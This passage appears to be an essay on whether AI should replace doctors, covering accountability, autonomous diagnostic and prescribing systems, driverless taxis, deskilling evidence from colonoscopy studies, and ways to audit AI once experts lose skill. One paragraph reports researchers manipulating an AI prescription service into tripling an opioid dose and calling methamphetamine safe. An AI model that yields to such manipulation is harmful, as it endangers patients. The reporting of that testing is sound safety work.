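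### What else a doctor does

The advertising executive Rory Sutherland describes a mistake he calls the doorman fallacy. O'Reilly illustrates it with a hotel that installs automatic doors because it thinks a doorman's only job is to open them. The hotel then finds that the doorman also greeted guests and gave the place its character. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, doormen still work in expensive apartment buildings, where they accept parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Wachter applies the fallacy to medicine. Doctors do more than diagnose. They also break bad news and help people choose a treatment that suits them.

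Wachter agrees that AI will often make better decisions from a given set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way, but he thinks patients will still value the rest of what doctors do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that no one dies because a building keeps its doorman, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions take drugs that guidelines advise against for people their age.

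Those numbers show that doctors' mistakes matter, but not how many of them AI would prevent. The comparison with doormen suggests that a hospital could let AI make the diagnosis and have a doctor explain it, without letting the doctor overrule it, just as a building can have automatic doors and a doorman who doesn't hold them shut. If having doctors review the AI's diagnoses adds two mistakes per 100 patients, the hospital should ask whether the review is worth those mistakes. The comfort a doctor provides doesn't count as a benefit of the review, because patients could have it without the review.

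Doctors also console patients, but it is unclear that only a doctor can do this. Prasad, an oncologist, guesses that oncologists spend perhaps 5% of their week on long talks about dying, and asks how much of that time requires an oncologist, when a palliative care doctor or a nurse might console the patient instead. Lantos, a physician and bioethicist who became seriously ill, found his doctors excellent at high-tech treatment but says that chatbots were better at understanding what was going on, though one patient's experience proves little. The things doctors do besides diagnosis are a reason to keep somebody with the patient, but that person may not need ten years of medical training.

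### Who answers for the decision

The AMA holds that doctors must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would probably say no today, though that may change if AI turns out to save more lives. Whyte makes a better point in a remark quoted by The Medical Republic: Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks."

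Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman develop this idea in the Annals of Internal Medicine, as reported in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Rodman was a senior author of Brodeur's study, so he is unlikely to underestimate AI. He and Parsons expect AI to do more and more diagnosis. But they argue that the choice of treatment often has no correct answer, because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Good doctors often depart from guidelines for this reason, and somebody has to answer for the decision, which a system with nothing to lose cannot do.

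Part of this argument concerns motivation. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently. That is plausible, but if it leads to better decisions, patients' health should be better too, and researchers could check whether it is. A system that made fewer harmful decisions than clinicians would be the safer choice even with nothing at stake.

Accountability also gives injured patients someone to blame and to sue. A company can fill that role, as the manufacturer does when a pacemaker is faulty. The law is not ready for AI companies to do the same, because current liability rules are based on the assumption that a human is supervising, as epocrates notes. But keeping a doctor in charge would not necessarily be fairer. In an interview in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls that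 the legal scholar Michelle Mello asked whether it is fair for a patient to sue a doctor over an AI system's mistake if the system was right the last 20 times and the doctor had learned to trust it.

Parsons and Rodman would not want that arrangement either. They say a clinician truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it, so a doctor who signs whatever the system recommends is accountable in name only.

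Their argument is strongest when a choice depends on what the patient wants. Suppose the AI system is right that the shadow has a 10% chance of being a tumour. Whether that justifies a biopsy depends partly on how much the patient fears cancer and how much she fears the needle, so even a perfectly accurate estimate can't settle the decision for her. The decision is hers, and the specialist's role is to help her think it through. This is a good reason for her to want a person to talk to, but it doesn't justify that person overruling the system's estimate of 10%.

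### Where AI already acts alone

AI has been making some medical decisions without a doctor for years. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the images. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it. Its maker also accepts liability for the system's mistakes, which supports the view that a company can take responsibility for them.

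In 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the targets and limits in advance, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to get help. The Hindustan Times describes this as limited autonomy.

Utah went further in January 2026 with a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes often-misused drugs, such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's approval. The patient already has a prescription from a human doctor, so the AI only has to decide whether anything has changed.

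These systems all do narrow jobs, and each can pass a difficult case to a person. Language models that will discuss anything are harder to restrict. The Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) reports that researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose and describing methamphetamine as safe. Patients can also lie to human doctors to get drugs, but a trick that fools one copy of an AI system will probably fool every copy.

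### When there is no doctor to replace

In the Los Angeles Times article, an emergency physician who recently joined an AI company argues that cost and a shortage of doctors leave many Americans to choose between AI and no care, and that most do not have a trusted family doctor as the alternative. Patients run out of an essential drug and can't get a refill, or wait months to see a diabetes specialist. Only 1% of patients with heart failure receive the recommended combination of drugs, and the US government is asking companies to develop AI that can manage the disease by itself.

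In these conditions, an AI system can find more disease than doctors do, even if it is less accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have serious eye damage, and that eye specialists would detect 95 of them if they examined everyone. If only half of the 1,000 see a specialist, the specialists will find about 48. A system with the accuracy of IDx-DR would find about 87 if clinics used it on everyone. It would also unnecessarily refer about 95 people without serious eye damage, which is a burden if specialists are scarce.

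These patients have no doctor, so there is no worry that doctors will make the AI worse, and most of the worry about losing what else doctors do also disappears. But it matters more that the system works with real people, because nobody will be there to notice if it doesn't. In Bean's study, people with only search engines and common sense did better at naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot, so AI may not be better than nothing.

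Some people object that this would create a second-class service. The physician Rajiva Gupta argues in the Hindustan Times that India must not give AI-only care to people who can't afford a doctor, and that systems tested elsewhere may not suit Indian patients. Rebecca Payne, one of Bean's co-authors, says in The Doctor that no amount of digital technology can make up for a lack of resources. Wachter has called AI-only care medicine's "economy class". They are right that governments could use AI as an excuse for not training doctors. But that is a reason to keep training doctors, and it would be hard to explain to someone who is going blind why she can't have a test that works in the meantime. And if the JAMA paper is right, patients who pay extra for a doctor's judgement will get worse diagnoses than those who get AI-only care.

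### The same argument about taxi drivers

Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping doctors in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. The comparison is a little misleading, because the machine helps the driver in such a car, whereas a doctor in the loop corrects the machine. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for anyone to conclude much about deaths. But their injury record is good enough to test the argument on another occupation, driving.

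Taxi drivers are experts only in a loose sense, but their work is skilled and passengers depend on it. Waymo's figures imply that comparable human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile. A backup driver in a Waymo car would have to notice a mistake within a second or two, after hundreds of hours in which nothing happened. Such a driver could plausibly cause more crashes than they prevented, though the crash figures don't show this.

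The figures also come from real passengers on public streets, and they measure injuries, which people want to avoid for their own sake. Ranji asks whether better diagnoses lead to better health, but nobody has to infer fewer injuries from better driving, because Waymo measured the injuries directly.

Besides driving, taxi drivers lift suitcases, help frail passengers to the door and notice when someone is ill. Some passengers need this help, and a city with only driverless taxis would have to provide it in another way. But most passengers would not accept five times the risk of a crash to have someone lift a suitcase. An injured passenger can also hold Waymo accountable by suing it, and Waymo has more money than a taxi driver.

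The argument therefore works for driving on the kinds of road where Waymo has built up its record. Even there, the company still relies on people for other tasks. When a car can't interpret something, it can request advice from staff at a remote centre, who still have to know what a good driver would do.

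## Who can check the AI if human experts lose their skills

Waymo's remote staff presumably learned what a good driver would do by driving. If people stopped driving, the company would have to teach its staff another way. Hospitals could face a harder version of this problem. Suppose the patient's hospital lets its AI system read chest scans alone because the system makes half as many mistakes as the radiologists. Twenty years later, the hospital wants to know whether the system is still that accurate, but hardly anyone there can read a scan.

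Much of the evidence for judging an AI system comes from working experts. They write many of the answer keys that developers use to test AI, and they sat on the panels that judged AMIE's treatment plans and the diagnoses in the Boston emergency study. Under Bergman's licensing proposal, clinicians would review a new system's cases for a supervised period. Experts are also the people most likely to notice a strange mistake that no test was designed to find. If a hospital replaces its radiologists because of such evidence, it may be unable to collect that evidence again.

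The hospital might not notice that its radiologists have lost skill, because the system's scores could improve. Suppose the system gets 950 of 1,000 scans right, and radiologists test it by re-reading them all and scoring how often they agree with it. Each scan shows either a tumour or a scar, and the radiologists are right 90% of the time, whether or not the system is right. They agree with it on 86% of scans and catch 45 of its 50 mistakes. Now suppose their successors are right only 80% of the time, and adopt the system's answer on half the scans without properly examining them. Agreement rises to 88.5%, but they catch only 20 of the 50 mistakes.

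### What happened when doctors got used to AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of an expert's skill from leaving work to a machine, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, and it was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

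Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648) when working without it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, still below their rate before it was introduced.

AI may have reversed half of the decline in detection that its own introduction caused, but a researcher who saw only the later months would conclude that it raised detection by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials exaggerated AI's benefit in this way, because some of the doctors working without it had already grown used to it.

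A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, and the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their earlier rates were high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

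Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. Inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for a patient whose adenoma they missed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

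| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to about 0.7 times their earlier level, which is below that range, so a lasting decline of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

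Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could have hidden any deskilling.

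In all these studies, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. Replacement would be a more severe test, since a radiologist might not read a scan for years. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes what may be the closest evidence, a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks.

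### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some skills are not worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

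This is a fair warning against assuming that every lost skill is a disaster. But surgeons who could not open an abdomen could still tell that a patient was bleeding, so they knew when the new methods had failed. A radiologist who can no longer read scans has lost the ability she would need to notice that the AI was wrong. Hospitals can more safely let a skill disappear if they have another way to tell when it is needed.

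Chehade's example also took up to two decades to turn out well. Until the new methods improved, some patients presumably needed a surgeon who could operate the old way.

### Where the next reviewers come from

Doctors who train with AI may never develop the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard worries more about her students and residents. Junior doctors learn largely from routine cases, which are often the easiest to give to AI. A radiologist who has seen few ordinary scars may later struggle to recognise an unusual one.

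Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant, according to Qazinform. Both groups finished the task, but on a quiz afterwards those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users did especially badly at finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is what somebody reviewing an AI's work has to do. One task and one quiz don't show how years of working with AI would affect engineers' skills, but the result is a reason not to assume that people learn a job by watching AI do it.

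Reviewing an AI may also take more experience than doing the job with its help. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* describes an experiment in which doctors read mammograms with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The least experienced group read 20% correctly, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%. If AI takes over the junior work, hospitals may run short of highly experienced doctors, who caught the most mistakes in the experiment but still missed more than half.

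The shortage would appear slowly. Suppose a region has 100 radiologists, evenly spread in age, with careers of 30 years, and it stops training new ones. After 15 years it still has 50, which may be plenty if AI reads most scans. If it then discovers a serious fault in the AI and resumes training, which takes ten years, it will have about 17 radiologists left when the first new ones qualify. Hospitals have little reason to prevent this, because each can save money by hiring radiologists trained by another hospital.

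Clinicians interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested requiring doctors to do a certain amount of work without AI, and having younger doctors redo work that the AI has done. These ideas are sensible, but nobody knows how well they work. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

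### Whether somebody has to answer for the result

The loss of experts would make one of Koskinen's worries more pressing, even if the AI were accurate. Scientists can't recheck everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable choices. Someone classifying scans for a study, for example, must decide how many false alarms to accept to find one more tumour, which the scans alone can't determine. Scientists keep this trust reasonable by training one another, documenting their work and reviewing each other's papers, which requires trustworthy reviewers.

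In Koskinen's view, an opaque AI does not fit into this arrangement. It can't answer for its choices as a colleague could, and nobody else can answer for them as engineers can for an ordinary instrument. She gives the example of a printed patch that, for reasons that aren't entirely clear, makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. Anyone would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but a scientist might miss a subtler mistake.

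Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although they can't explain everything that happens in the child's brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could be responsible for anything. Peters thinks it is enough for developers to design, monitor and control a system so that it works reliably, and for independent bodies to audit it.

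The comparison with parents doesn't help much. It shows that somebody can owe compensation for an opaque system's mistakes, but before using a result, a scientist also needs somebody who can vouch for it. The point about researchers' own minds is better. Koskinen responded that researchers can at least state their classification criteria when a colleague asks. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who justifies a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to deposits on a brain scan and citing her training and past accuracy. A program can also highlight part of a scan, and developers can hide that part to see whether the AI's answer changes.

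This test can show that the highlighted part influenced the AI, but someone still has to know whether it should have. For a brain scan, that requires knowledge of Alzheimer's disease. So Peters may have shown that scientists can trust AI-based results today, but not that they could still do so if there were no neuroradiologists.

*Of opaque oracles* offers a reply that depends less on explanations. It discusses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, and argues that scientists don't need to trust the system or understand how it works, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability for the use in question. This seems right, and it keeps the most plausible part of Koskinen's argument, since people still have to answer for the tests. How much those people need to know about the field depends on the test.

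### Tests that don't need an expert in the same job

Some outcomes are plain to anyone. Cities could count injuries from driverless cars even if nobody remembered how to drive, and people could compare forecasts with the actual weather without any meteorologists. A blood test can show whether an AI's insulin doses are controlling a diabetic's blood sugar.

Doctors can check an AI used in breast cancer screening by counting the cancers that appear after an all-clear, which requires them to diagnose cancer but not to read mammograms. However, this takes a great many patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the Swedish trial, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed cancer between screenings when radiologists used AI, compared with 1.76 under the usual procedure. Even with about 106,000 women, the difference could have been due to chance. For a rare disease, a hospital might wait decades for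 enough cases, and the developer would probably have replaced the system several times by then.

Computers can check mathematical proofs and some properties of software. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that at the frontier of research, even in mathematics, somebody very skilled has to check the answer. That is too strong for a proof written in Lean, which a computer can check, but somebody skilled still has to check that the statement being proved is the intended one. Mathematics could therefore need fewer people to check proofs, as long as enough people still understand what the theorems are supposed to mean.

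### Keeping a few experts to audit the system

A hospital network could also let AI read every scan and keep a few radiologists to re-read a random sample. Suppose the system reads a million scans a year and gets 1% wrong. Radiologists re-read 10,000 of them without seeing its answers, which would take one person about 200 days at 50 scans a day. If they are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the system's, they will disagree with it on about 1,080 scans, and the system will be wrong on only 90 of those.

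If the system's error rate then doubled, the number of disagreements would rise only to about 1,160, an increase that could be due to chance. To detect the problem, the auditors would have to investigate the disagreements with biopsies, older scans or follow-up appointments, which would reveal about 180 real mistakes instead of 90. So even auditors who are less accurate than the AI can check it in radiology and other fields where a further test can show who was right.

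The sample would also give the auditors practice. Trainees could record their own reading of each scan before seeing the AI's, which would give the hospital an independent opinion and the trainees experience they would otherwise lose to automation. The hospital would need more than one or two auditors, however, because auditors need colleagues to train them and notice their mistakes.

In law and public policy, there is often no test beyond expert opinion, as with advice to settle out of court. An audit by a few lawyers would mainly show how often they disagree with the AI. A larger profession whose members still form their own opinions and argue with one another would protect clients better. Replacing experts in these fields would therefore do the most damage to people's ability to judge the AI.

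### Learning from the AI

Experts might also keep up by learning from the systems that outperform them. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal states for patterns that seemed to represent strategic ideas. They kept the ideas that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn, then chose chess positions to illustrate them.

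Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. After studying the moves AlphaZero preferred, all four did better on new positions that illustrated the same ideas. Four players is a small sample, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice. But the experiment suggests that an opaque system can contain knowledge that people can learn, at least if they are already experts.

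Just working with AI may not teach people much. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but they showed no clear improvement once it was off, after adjustment for differences between patients. The grandmasters, in contrast, studied examples that researchers had chosen for teaching.

Learning from the system one is supposed to check is also risky. "Better" in the chess experiment meant choosing AlphaZero's moves more often, which is reasonable because its victories show how good those moves are. A radiologist who learned from an AI in the same way might pick up its mistakes, and her agreement would then be weaker evidence that it was right. She can guard against this by testing any new sign of cancer against biopsies before relying on it. A lawyer who learns from a chatbot how judges are likely to think has far fewer results to test those lessons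 against.
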